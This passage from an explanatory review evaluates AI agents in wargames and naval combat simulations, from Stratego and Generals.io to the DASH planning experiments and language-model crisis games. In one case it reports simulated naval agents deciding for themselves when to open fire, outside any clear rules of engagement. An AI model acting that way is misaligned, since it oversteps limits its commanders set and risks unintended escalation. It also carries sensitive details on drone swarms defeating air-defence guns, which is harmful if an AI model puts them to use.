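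The program doesn't simply choose the move with the highest average, because that would make it predictable. It adjusts the move network's original probabilities instead. Leaving out a second, weaker pull towards random moves, the rule is:

new probability of a move ∝ old probability × exp(Q / c)

Q is the move's average forecast, and c sets how closely the search must stay to the original probabilities. The researchers used a c of 0.02. If the move network gives move A a probability of 60 per cent and move B 40 per cent, and the search gives them Q values of 0.50 and 0.52, B's probability rises to about 64 per cent and A's falls to about 36 per cent. The program then draws its move at random from the new probabilities.

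In tests between programs, the move network alone had an Elo rating of 2,095, and search with this restraint raised it to 2,218. When the researchers removed the tie to the original probabilities, the rating fell to 1,733, far below that of the network alone. The unrestrained search used the move network as its model of the enemy and found moves that exploited the network's quirks, but those moves failed against other opponents. An adviser that searches for the best reply to one modelled enemy could make the same mistake.

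Games against a human also provide some evidence that search helps. The team built another agent for Barrage Stratego, a shorter version with eight pieces a side. Without search, it beat Pim Niemeijer, the top-ranked player, by 26 wins to 21 with 3 draws. With search, it won 31 to 14 with 5 draws. Counting draws as half, its score rose from 55 to 67 per cent, even though Niemeijer had already had 50 games to study a very similar opponent.

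### The match with Niemeijer

Niemeijer was also the opponent in the main test of Ataraxos at full Stratego. He has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. The match took place in July 2025, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026). Niemeijer played 20 games over three weeks and received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. The researchers told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly.

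Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. Counting draws as half, it scored 17 out of 20, or 85 per cent. Under the Elo formula, that score implies a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.85 / 0.15), or about 300 points. Because there were only 20 games, a rough 95 per cent interval runs from about 170 points to more than 600, and it is too narrow because it treats the games as independent. Still, a 170-point lead would be a clear advantage over perhaps the best player in the game's history. At the world championship that August, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against other players.

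The earlier attempt was DeepNash, which DeepMind introduced in 2022. It also learned by self-play but did not search before each move. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) cites Ars Technica's explanation that DeepMind couldn't make search work because there were too many possibilities.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Computing | 1,024 nodes of Google's AI chips for two to three months | 16 Nvidia H100 processors for a week, then 4 for four days |
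| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| World championship demonstration | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that DeepNash had reached third place on Gravon, a Stratego website. Sokota and colleagues say that most strong players had left the site by then, and that DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were playing a program. They have an interest in the comparison because they built a rival program, but DeepNash's 19–9 record supports them, since it lost most of its games against the highest-ranked players. The two programs have never played each other. Sokota's team proposed a match, but DeepMind said DeepNash's code no longer worked.

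The cost comparison is less exact than it looks in the table. The length of DeepNash's training is one of its researchers' recollection. The figure for Ataraxos covers about 3,070 processor-hours at roughly $2.60 an hour at most, and leaves out salaries and earlier experiments. Still, these details can't explain a gap of several hundred times, so a small military research team could afford this kind of training if it had a suitable simulation.

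### An agent on a public ladder

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players expand across a grid and try to capture the enemy's base, called a general. Each player sees only their own squares and adjacent squares, plus a scoreboard with the size of the enemy's army and territory. Both sides move at the same time, once every half-second, so an agent can't make more moves than a person, although the person still has only half a second to think.

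In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for seven days on four processors, using only wins and losses as its reward. At first, random play almost never captured a general, so the agent had little to learn from. The team therefore placed the two generals a few squares apart and increased the distance as the agent improved.

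The agent then played for two months on the game's public ladder, where the site pairs players for rated games. It finished first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated humans by 189 to 67 and 32 to 18, counting some games played after the two months. A ladder tests an agent against many styles of play, but the agent may not stay in first place. Straka (2026), in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, writes that the agent had since slipped to second, as other people built on the code his team had released.

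This agent has no separate belief network and does not search, but the researchers found that one part of its network seemed to track the hidden general. After the two sides had met, but before the agent had seen the general, the network's attention peaked on the correct three-by-three block of squares 32 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for random guessing. This suggests that ordinary self-play can teach some of what Ataraxos uses a special network to do, though it does not prove that the agent used the information to choose its moves.

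An earlier version was much weaker. It first imitated 16,320 human games, then trained by self-play and became so aggressive that players who knew how to defend could beat it. Rewards for gaining land, armies and castles helped it into the top 25, but it still won only about a tenth of its games against the best humans. The later version used neither the human games nor the extra rewards. Straka credits this mainly to a faster simulator, which went from about 3,500 steps a second to tens of millions, though the new agent also had a different network.

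### What Strategy Robot has disclosed

Much less is public about the agent in the Marine Corps's Mindgame Tournament. According to MeriTalk's report of the announcement, Strategy Robot's system uses "strategic reasoning and computational game theory" to generate, evaluate and adapt courses of action. Game theory suggests an interest in equilibrium strategies, and generating and evaluating options sounds like search, but the description is too general to establish how the agent works.

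The agent's reported ability to adjust its tactics during a game could mean several things. It might respond to each new position while its networks stay fixed, as Ataraxos did throughout its match with Niemeijer. It might instead learn a particular player's habits, or its developers might retrain it between games. Someone who plays the agent repeatedly would face a quite different opponent in each case.

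Sandholm's academic work is easier to examine. He started the company in early 2018 to build on his poker research, according to Card Player. Sokota and colleagues say the methods behind his poker program Libratus are among those that need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, so a carrier battle would need more than these methods. One candidate is the approach in Zhang and Sandholm's *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2026), which reports superhuman play at Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board. Sokota and colleagues mention this research as a possible way to improve Ataraxos's search.

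These accounts don't show that Strategy Robot uses that method in Command PE. The company's public descriptions leave out test results, whether the agent learned by self-play, how much it searches, how it estimates hidden forces, how much computing it needs and which decisions it leaves to scripts. Sandholm and some of the Ataraxos researchers work at Carnegie Mellon, but he did not co-write the paper, and its results are not evidence about his company's agent.

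### Why a naval simulation is harder

Eugene Vinitsky, who worked on Ataraxos, says in MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* that hidden information matters in military operations, among other areas. But a naval simulation has several other difficulties that Stratego doesn't.

A Stratego player moves one piece at a time, while a naval commander may have to give orders to many units at once. If a carrier group has 20 ships and aircraft, and each has ten possible orders, there are 10²⁰ combinations. The number of combinations grows quickly even in a small part of the problem. *Strike Group Defender*, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, points out that assigning five countermeasures to five threats allows more than 100 combinations. Matching them one to one gives 120, and ten of each gives more than 3.6 million. An agent can't give each combination its own probability,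 so its developers have to divide the decision into parts without losing the coordination between ships.

Time is another difficulty, because a naval battle has no natural turns. If the agent makes a decision every ten seconds, looking 40 decisions ahead covers less than seven minutes, about a third of the flight of a missile that takes 20 minutes to reach its target. An agent that made a decision every ten minutes could look much further ahead, but it would miss the 90 seconds in which a ship has to defend itself. Developers often assign slow and fast decisions to different parts of an agent.

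Simulation speed may be the biggest practical obstacle. The Ataraxos team designed its simulator to process about ten million board updates a second and to restart from any mid-game position, which search requires. If a naval simulation ran 1,000 times faster than real time, a 12-hour battle would take about 43 seconds. One copy of the simulation would then need about 223 years to play 163 million battles, and 1,000 copies would need nearly three months. Search would also be too slow to respond to the incoming missile, because a single copy would need 20 minutes to run 1,000 continuations of 20 minutes each.

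Developers can speed up the simulation by removing detail, but the agent may then learn to win in ways that work only because that detail is missing. Sokota and colleagues likewise limit their claim that their approach is practical to problems with "fast, accurate simulators". A Stratego simulator can be both fast and accurate because the game's rules fit on a few pages.

Naval scenarios also change. Every Stratego game uses the same board and gives each player the same 40 pieces, so players know that the enemy has one Flag. A naval commander may not know how many submarines the enemy has, or whether there are any. Generals.io varies its maps, but its rules stay the same. A new missile with twice the range would change which distances are safe, when ships should use their radars and what a distant contact might mean. An agent trained before the missile appeared would need more training, unless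 it had already trained on a wide variety of weapons and ranges.

Finally, a naval battle has no agreed goal like capturing the Flag, so the developers have to choose what earns points. In early experiments, Straka changed the reward weights on land, armies and castles and got agents with visibly different styles, including one that expanded harder and one that hoarded its army. In theory, those extra rewards should not have changed which strategy was best. In a naval simulation, the weights would define which strategy is best, and the agent would learn whatever priorities the developers had built into them.

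The guarantee in the convoy game also depends on one side's gain being the other's loss. Two navies may both want to avoid sinking a neutral tanker or turning a skirmish into a wider war. An equilibrium strategy then no longer guarantees a good result against every opponent, and there may be several equilibria that suit the two sides differently. Ataraxos's methods also produced strong agents for a cooperative card game and a team card game, so self-play and search can work outside purely competitive games, although the rules of those games still specified every player's goal.

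## Results in naval and other combat simulations

Most published agents for military simulations have played against scripted opponents or other programs, and very few have faced skilled officers. Beating a script shows that an agent can learn something useful in a complicated simulation, but not how an officer would have done from the same position. Without that comparison, a win rate of 85 per cent might be impressive or might be what any competent junior officer would achieve.

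### One fixed plan in Command

An agent reached that win rate in Command PE. *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, a paper by Chance, Pender and colleagues for NATO's science organisation, describes the work. The researchers work for Frazer-Nash, a British consultancy. Their agent played Red because they wanted to show planners how an enemy might respond to a plan.

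In their scenario, Blue tries to capture a small coastal area with two groups of tanks and a frigate. Red's forces include a frigate of the same type and six F-35C aircraft. Blue follows the same plan in every game, and if Red does nothing, Blue takes the area within an hour. To win, Red has to learn to concentrate its aircraft's guided weapons on Blue's land forces.

The agent learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and gradually favouring those that earned more reward. It received half a point for moving a unit and 5 points for attacking. A win earned 100 points plus one for every step left out of a maximum of 10,800, so winning after 3,000 steps was worth 7,900 points. The team also tried a curiosity reward, which pushed the agent towards situations it hadn't seen. A separate network predicted what the battle would look like after the agent's next action, and the agent earned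 more when the prediction was badly wrong.

An agent with only the curiosity reward improved quickly but couldn't keep up a high win rate, and one with only the ordinary rewards learned more slowly. The agent with both did best, winning 85 per cent of 500 test games.

With 500 games the margin of error is only about 3 percentage points, but the figure applies to a single enemy plan, in which Blue's tanks never change their route or wait for the aircraft to leave. An agent that has faced the same attack many times can learn its timing, and even a short delay in Blue's advance might make what it has learned less useful. Chance and colleagues list making the tool more general among their next steps. They had no human or scripted Red player for comparison in this scenario, so it is unknown whether Red's air power makes winning hard or easy.

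The agent's task may also have been easier than a human player's. Each Red unit received the distance and relative position of every other unit in the scenario, apparently including enemies that Red's sensors had not detected. If so, the agent did not have to search for them.

Training ran at about 85 steps a second, and training and testing together took about 35 hours. The Stratego simulator used for Ataraxos was more than 100,000 times faster, although a step in Command involves far more than moving one piece.

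### Commanders, managers and operators

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School have tried to make learning easier for AI agents by dividing up the decisions. In *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming*, Black and Darken (2024) wrote that reinforcement learning had "yet to perform at or above the human level" in the long, complex tasks typical of combat simulations. The AlphaDogfight Trials result is consistent with this, because the winning agent only had to fly one aircraft in a short fight.

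Their approach is hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which higher-level agents set goals for lower-level ones. A commander looks at a coarse map and gives each manager a goal and a condition for ending it. The manager uses a more detailed picture to turn its goal into tasks for individual units. An operator then moves one unit. If a game lasts 30 turns and the commander makes a decision every ten, it has three decisions to learn from instead of 30, so it can more easily work out which one won or lost the game.

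Black and Darken planned to train one level at a time, starting at the bottom, while holding the others fixed. If all the levels learned at once, the commander would be learning which orders work while its subordinates kept changing how they carried them out. A hierarchy also rules out some plans, so the best plan within it may not be the best overall. For example, a commander that can only assign areas will never learn a plan that depends on one ship arriving at an exact moment.

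They built and tested parts of the design in Atlatl, whose combat rules are deliberately simple and involve no randomness. One part is a collection of scripted and learned players. Before each move, a separate network for each player forecasts the final score if that player took over for the rest of the game, and the agent uses the player with the highest forecast. This combination did 62.6 per cent better than the best single player. Adding players that were weak overall still helped, probably because each was good in a few situations. The forecasts assume that Red plays in one particular way, so the agent could choose badly against a Red player who plays differently.

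Black and Darken trained an agent whose units each get exact information about nearby spaces and a summary of everything further away, in which distant objects count for less. They trained a second agent that saw the whole board. Both played on a small board with two to four units a side. Over 1,000 games, the whole-board agent averaged 1,096 points, the local agent 1,071 and a scripted agent 814.

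Both learned agents scored about a third more than the script, but every game began from a single position, the one the agents had trained on. When the researchers varied the starting position, the whole-board agent learned very slowly and the local agents learned much faster. The researchers had not yet finished comparing those agents with the script.

Black reports in his June 2024 dissertation that the first tests of the complete hierarchy "did not show improved performance". His simpler combination of a learned manager and scripted units did improve performance, so the difficulty seems to lie more in getting several learned levels to work together than in dividing up the decisions.

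Naval developers are now using the same idea. *Decision Support for Submarine Torpedo Countermeasures using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Kang, 2026) describes a system that advises a submarine commander under torpedo attack. A high-level agent chooses among low-level agents that specialise in evading different kinds of threat, and the commander receives a recommended course and countermeasures. *Curriculum-Based Advanced Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Submarine Countermeasures*, by Kang and Kwon (2026) of the South Korean company LIG Nex1, adds a training method that picks scenarios by how much the agent is still learning from them. The summaries of these talks mention no comparison with submarine officers, so they don't overturn what Black and Darken wrote in 2024.

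### A frigate, a tanker and agents on both sides

Replacing the scripted opponent with a second learning agent gives the first agent an opponent that adapts. Borchert, Brandlhuber and Dzaack (2025) did this for a naval battle in *Thinking before sinking*, a study written for the Defense AI Observatory at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg and funded by the German armed forces and the European Union. Livsey (2025) reviewed it under the same title in the *Naval Review*.

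A Blue frigate escorts a tanker past several Red fast attack craft, and an agent controls each vessel. The attack craft carry various weapons. The frigate has a 76 mm gun, which seemed to achieve little, and two or four short-range guns of a type ships use as a last defence against missiles. The agents fought the battle many times and learned from earlier runs.

Both sides improved. The attack craft learned not to all chase the same target at once, while the frigate manoeuvred aggressively and fired its short-range guns first at the more threatening boats. Borchert and colleagues concluded that coordination by AI has military value beyond massing firepower.

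Livsey considered that conclusion worth taking seriously but found the tactics poor. One Red boat had missiles with a range of 150 miles, yet it came close enough for the frigate's short-range guns to destroy it. The frigate seemed to have no missiles, so a competent Red side could have sunk it from a safe distance. Judging from the study's diagrams, Livsey thought most runs would have earned "a firm fail" for a student training as a principal warfare officer, the Royal Navy officer who directs a ship's fighting. He also couldn't work out the rules for opening fire. The agents seemed to decide for themselves when to shoot first, which helped them in the scenario but might have serious political consequences in reality.

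His criticism points to a weakness that simple self-play shares. Two sides can get better against each other and still play badly. If the frigate's side improves only against boats that always come close, it learns nothing about fighting a captain who stays 100 miles away. An expert like Livsey can notice this problem when the win rate doesn't show it.

Livsey still took the work seriously because of where it might lead. He said the agents were not outperforming humans but could now do something "vaguely comparable". He argued that faster computers, better models, adjusted rewards and a few million more runs could achieve a lot.

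That argument is reasonable if the simulation is fast enough. At the speed Chance and colleagues reached in Command, a million games of 10,800 steps each would take about four years on the same equipment. The Hamburg team may avoid some of this difficulty because it started with a fairly simple simulation. Livsey praises that choice for a different reason, which is that it makes agents less likely to learn tricks that depend on details of the software.

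Two of the three authors, Brandlhuber and Dzaack, also work in industry. *Erfolg braucht Taktik*, a paper by Borchert, Brandlhuber and Schaal on the German research project GhostPlay, lists Brandlhuber as chief technology officer of the Munich company 21strategies. thyssenkrupp Marine Systems names Dzaack as co-head of its Future Tech team in an announcement of GhostPlay@SEA, a naval project that its electronics division leads. These industry roles make outside reviews of the findings more valuable, but they don't make the findings wrong.

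GhostPlay has published more figures for land warfare. *Are You REDy?* describes simulated drone swarms attacking the Gepard, a German anti-aircraft gun system. In 10,000 scenarios not used in training, swarms on conventional flight paths succeeded about one time in ten. A swarm that flew low and slowly against a modern automated Gepard succeeded four times in ten. When the drones also learned to coordinate, dropping their own targets if that helped the group, they succeeded eight times in ten.

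Comparing four with eight shows what coordination adds. The article also compares automated guns with manually operated ones, and finds that a coordinated swarm needs four drones to overcome a manual Gepard, instead of about seven. However, it describes no human players, so the manual operator appears to be simulated, with delays for tasks such as zooming in on a small drone. A real crew might do better or worse than the simulated one.

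Two other naval projects use methods from game theory. The Adversarial Lab describes Sea Lock, a simulated blockade in which surface ships scout, jam each other's electronics and exchange missile salvoes. It compares agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with others trained by a form of self-play. This is a developer's product description, and comparing the developer's own agents can show only which training method works better.

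*Simulating ASW* uses agents that hunt submarines without relying on learning. They calculate the chance of detection at different sonar depths, then use game theory to choose a depth, because the best place to listen depends on where the submarine expects them to listen, as with the convoy and its two routes. The purpose is to make the simulation's results more believable, since a sonar that performs well against a badly handled submarine may do worse against a well-handled one.

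### A person's plan against a trained agent

Chance and colleagues made one comparison with a person, in RET, a simpler simulator that Frazer-Nash developed itself. Blue armour, protected by anti-aircraft missiles, advances on two bridges, and Red's aircraft have to destroy it before it captures the bridges. Here the Red units had to rely on their own sensors and communications. After 17,587 training games, the agent won 91 per cent of 200 test games, compared with 27 per cent for a plan written by a user.

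The agent used recognisable tactics. It held its aircraft at the edge of enemy missile range until all those assigned to attack the air defences could strike together, and it kept the bombers back until their route was clear. It also sent fighters to protect a satellite ground station, apparently because Red won more often when the satellite kept reporting Blue's positions. Chance and colleagues warn that a real commander might not accept the risks the agent took, but they think Blue's planners should still prepare for such an attack.

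The gap between 91 and 27 per cent is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how experienced the user was. The agent may also have had more chance to react during the battle, since it could give each unit a new order every ten seconds. If the user wrote the whole plan beforehand and couldn't change it, some of the gap comes from the agent reacting to events rather than planning better. The researchers could separate the two effects by letting the user give orders during the battle, or by recording the agent's moves from one game and replaying them as a fixed plan in others.

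### Missile defence learned from human players

Strike Group Defender, a training game about protecting ships from missiles, provides a better comparison with human players. In *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2018), Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues trained a program to play it using records of games that people had won. The team included Julie Shah of MIT and researchers from MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

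The player defends a ship with decoys, which imitate a target to draw missiles away. The study used five types of decoy and ten types of missile. A hot decoy may attract a heat-seeking missile, while other missiles may head for the nearest or furthest target. Some decoys last for the whole battle and others burn out. A decoy that saves the ship from one missile can steer a later missile into it.

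Players earned 10,000 points for each missile they neutralised. They lost 5,000 for each hit and between 25 and 1,000 for each decoy they used. The game also added or subtracted a point or two for every second that a missile followed a decoy or the ship.

In all, 35 people played 311 games. The main test used 16 attack scenarios in which at least one player had protected the ship from every missile. Twenty-seven people had played these scenarios a total of 162 times. The players were staff and contractors at a government-funded research centre. Some had professional experience or training in missile defence, and others had only a general knowledge of it.

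The program learned from comparisons. If a player chose one of ten options, the researchers recorded a preference for it over each of the other nine. They also recorded the nine comparisons in reverse, as examples of what not to prefer, so one decision produced 18 examples. The program used these examples to build a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about matters such as whether a decoy would distract a missile or lure it into the ship. It used a second decision tree to learn when to act and when to wait. Because each decision produced so many examples, the program could learn from very few games.

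The researchers trained the program on one successful game from each of 15 scenarios and tested it on the 16th, repeating this until they had tested it on all 16. The program averaged 87,540 points, compared with 74,728 for the human players. This difference of 12,812 points is a little less than the 15,000-point difference between diverting a missile and being hit by it. The program scored higher than the human average in 12 scenarios and lower in four.

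Gombolay and colleagues report a p-value below 0.011 for this 12–4 result, meaning that it would be very unlikely if the program and the average player were equally good. But the chance of at least 12 heads in 16 coin tosses is about 3.8 per cent, whereas 1.1 per cent is the chance of at least 13. The result still narrowly passes the paper's 5 per cent threshold.

The comparison also favoured the program because it learned from games in which people had saved the ship, while the human average seems to include their failures and those of less experienced players. Beating that average doesn't show that the program would beat the people it learned from, or a group made up entirely of naval officers. The program's scores varied less from scenario to scenario than the human scores, so part of its advantage may have come from avoiding very bad games.

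In a further experiment, the researchers gave the program's solution to an optimiser, software that searches for the best possible schedule of decoys and can prove that no better one exists. A good starting solution lets the optimiser discard many worse ones without examining them. With this help, it found the best schedule 6.7 times faster on average, and 9.5 times faster for attacks by 20 missiles, twice as many as in the training game. The optimiser must be given details of which missiles will arrive, when and from where, but a ship's crew would know only part of this.

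The paper calls this method "human-machine collaborative optimization", but the people contributed only their past games. None of them received the program's advice while defending a ship, so the naval experiment did not measure whether players would accept good advice and reject bad advice. The team did test the method as an adviser in a simulated maternity ward, where 15 nurses accepted 88 per cent of its good recommendations and rejected 88 per cent of the deliberately bad ones. That is encouraging, although the nurses still accepted about one bad recommendation in eight.

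### Language models and senior officers

*Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University's National Security Institute (NSI), describes a wargame about a crisis in the Arctic. ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model by 2026, played Russia. Fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives, the most senior human opponents in any of this work, played Blue. Each spoke for a country, and together they had to reach decisions as an alliance.

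The institute didn't train the model for the game. It wrote instructions that made the model consider Russia's strategic priorities, the influence of its institutions and the risk of escalation on every turn, before producing a single Russian response. This task is very different from choosing which missile to shoot down, so the game isn't evidence that a language model can win a naval battle. An opponent like this can still be useful if its decisions are plausible and make the officers think, even if it can't handle a frigate.

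Sea Lock gives a language model a smaller role. In one version, the model helps shape the rewards to reflect military doctrine but doesn't command the ships. The ships' agents then learn from those rewards in the usual way, and they may learn the wrong priorities if the rewards misrepresent doctrine.

### Who the agents have played against

Of the combat simulations in the table below, only the AlphaDogfight Trials matched an agent directly against someone whose skill is clear, and they used a single pilot over five games. Strike Group Defender had many more players, but they included both experts and non-experts. The table is incomplete. For example, it includes no Chinese contests, although Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* lists an article on China's standards for "intelligent wargaming" among its recent stories. If the Marine Corps University publishes full results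 from the Mindgame Tournament, they could provide a much better human baseline for Command than any in the table.

| Work and task | Baseline | Test | Result | Skilled human baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance and colleagues, coastal defence in Command | One fixed enemy plan | 500 games | 85% wins | No |
| Black and Darken, combat on a small game board | Scripted agent | 1,000 games | 1,096 points against 814 | No |
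| Borchert and colleagues, frigate against attack craft | Learning agents on the other side | Many runs | Both sides improved, but Livsey judged the tactics poor | No |
| *Are You REDy?*, drones against anti-aircraft guns | Swarm without learned coordination | Simulated missions | 8 in 10 successes against 4 in 10 | No |
| Chance and colleagues, air attack in RET | A user's plan | 200 games | 91% wins against 27% | Skill not given |
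| US Army laboratory, brigade attack in StarCraft II | One player | 100 games by the agent, 10 by the player | Slightly higher score | Skill not given |
| Gombolay and colleagues, decoys against missiles | 27 players | 16 scenarios, 162 human games | Above the human average in 12 scenarios | Partly |
| AlphaDogfight Trials, simulated dogfight | One experienced Air Force pilot | 5 games | 5–0 | Yes, one person |

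## Comparing plans and judgements when nobody wins

The agents in that table fought simulated battles, so their developers could count wins or points. Many decision aids instead draft a plan or assess a crisis, and usually nobody fights the battle to test the advice. Some evaluators therefore ask experts to rate the plans, and others check how closely the software's choices resemble those of people in the same position.

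### Rating a plan

Suppose a naval staff has 30 minutes to plan how to protect a damaged frigate until a tug arrives. Officers and a planning aid each write five plans, and three experienced captains mark every plan as workable or unworkable. The captains may notice problems that a simulation leaves out, such as an order that a tired crew would probably misunderstand. They can also finish in an afternoon, and nobody has to build the scenario in a simulator.

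For the marks to be fair, the captains shouldn't know who wrote which plan, because a captain who expects software to make silly mistakes will probably find more of them. At least two captains should mark each plan separately, so that evaluators can see how much the marks depend on who gives them. The simple rate of agreement can mislead. If two captains each approve 80 per cent of plans at random, they will still agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

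κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the captains agree on 80 per cent of the plans, κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their marks are therefore much less consistent than they look from the 80 per cent figure alone.

"Workable" is also a low standard. It may mean only that the aircraft have enough fuel and the weapons suit their targets. Ten plans could meet that standard and all fail against the same submarine. Raters may reject a good plan because it is unfamiliar. Some of the surprising moves that Black and Darken hope to get from agents might well look like mistakes to a panel of experienced planners.

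### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force compared people and software in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments in Las Vegas in 2025. In the second experiment, DASH 2, teams had to match weapons with targets. Six companies and one Air Force team watched crews work without software and built tools based on what they saw. Teams with the tools then competed against teams without them.

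In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force recalled that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the people took 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the software's plans would not have worked. Claude's example was a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

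The U.S. Department of War reports that the software was about as accurate as people. That is compatible with Claude's complaint, since people write unworkable plans too. The department also reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Somebody still has to check them, and if an officer needs two minutes per plan, checking ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the human team needed to write its three, and checking 300 takes ten hours.

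Seven developer teams took part in DASH 3 in September 2025, along with military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems were more varied. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) lists planning an air strike, rerouting aircraft after damage to their base, gathering intelligence on an odd electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

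Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports the Air Force's figures. People typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 per cent of their options were considered viable and tactically valid. The software's recommendations were up to 90 per cent faster, and the best tool reached 97 per cent viability. Diena.lt, a Lithuanian news site, swapped the last two numbers, reporting that the AI was 97 per cent faster and that 90 per cent of its proposals were acceptable. This raised the reported share of bad plans from 3 per cent to 10. The speed figure is approximate. Cutting 19 minutes by 90 per cent leaves nearly two minutes, but Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme's team, also claimed that the tools could produce plans in under one.

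The Air Force's release omits the number of plans behind these percentages, who rated them, and whether the raters knew which plans came from software. It also compares the best tool with typical human performance. Choosing the best of several results raises the score, as under the Mindgame Tournament's best-five rule. If all seven teams' tools had a true viability of 80 per cent, and luck varied their scores with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best would score about 87 per cent on average. Luck on that scale can't explain the gap between 48 and 97, but a navy choosing a tool would want to know how the other six did.

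Ohlund himself gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training and put them under stress. Participants received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including tables of missile and jammer performance, and had one hour to solve problems that spanned several kinds of warfare. Most had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants also worked with unclassified approximations of the networks and data they normally use. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, but the best software did not.

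Before the tool scored 97 per cent, its developers had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. A fairer comparison would give the officers an equally well-prepared briefing, or count the developers' hours as part of the tool's planning time.

People in real wars face unfamiliar problems with too little time, so the result is relevant to them. It is much weaker evidence about a naval staff protecting a damaged ship, because the staff would be using its own systems to do a job it had practised.

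DASH 3 did not properly test the weakness that Claude described, either. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people introduced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. A tool could therefore earn a high rating without learning when cloud makes an infrared weapon useless.

Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. Wargaming Weekly lists a later experiment in which the Air Force and Space Force combined several AI tools. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave people something to build on. A flawed draft can still save time, but to measure that benefit, evaluators need to rate the plans that people finish with the tool's help.

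### Resemblance to human choices

Researchers can measure how closely software resembles human players without deciding which plan is best. They give both the same scenario and list of actions, then compare how often each group chooses each action. This is a sensible test for software meant to replace a player, but less useful for software meant to advise a commander. Software that always recommended what the commander's staff would have recommended might be quicker or cheaper, but its advice would be no better.

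*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three language models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The earlier conference version covered two models and 107 experts in 21 teams.

In their game, a US carrier group faces many small Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Each team advises the President, who wants to protect American service members' lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation, in that order. The team first recommends when the ships may open fire and how they may use a new AI weapon. Whatever the team recommends, the President lets the weapon fire automatically, and it kills or injures Chinese militia by mistake. The team then chooses a response. Teams can choose from 21 actions across the two moves. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and China's reaction, making eight versions of the game.

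Each model simulated whole teams of six people rather than playing against the experts. For each move, it wrote a discussion of about 1,050 words and then chose the team's actions. Each model played 80 games, ten in each version.

| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by experts (of 21) | Aggressive second move after an aggressive first | Aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first |
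|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

All three models are old by 2026 standards. Which one looks most human depends on the measure. GPT-3.5, the least capable, matched the experts on the most actions, but its first move affected its second less than theirs did. The experts were 29 percentage points less likely to make an aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first move than after an aggressive one. The gap was 26 points for GPT-4 and only 13 for GPT-3.5.

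Counting matches also gives firing on Chinese boats the same importance as increasing defence production. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two models to fire on the boats, and even more likely when its briefing included the President's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation.

A match means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference. If half the human teams choose an action, comparing 48 human teams with 80 simulated games will detect only differences of roughly 18 percentage points or more. A model that chose the action in 65 per cent of games would probably still count as a match.

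A model can also make each choice as often as the human teams do but combine the choices in ways no team did. Suppose half the human teams fire on the boats and call up reserves, while the other half do neither. A model that fires in half its games and calls up reserves only in the other half would match both frequencies, yet never make the same pair of choices as any human team. Lamparth and colleagues partly dealt with this by comparing whole sets of choices, and found considerable overlap between the models and the experts.

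Although their choices overlapped, the human and simulated teams reached them differently. The simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Longer discussions brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level of aggression, but made all three models choose too many actions. The models' choices did not change significantly when the researchers described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath.

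Even perfect agreement with the experts wouldn't show that a model gave good advice. The designers made sure that no action in the game, including doing nothing, was clearly best. Experts also disagree. If 60 per cent of teams recommend holding fire and 40 per cent recommend shooting, a model that matches them will also split 60 to 40, whichever recommendation is wiser. The experts in this study leaned towards an American perspective. If most of them shared a mistaken belief about China, a model without that belief would score lower even though it was right on that point.

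### A calmer GPT-4

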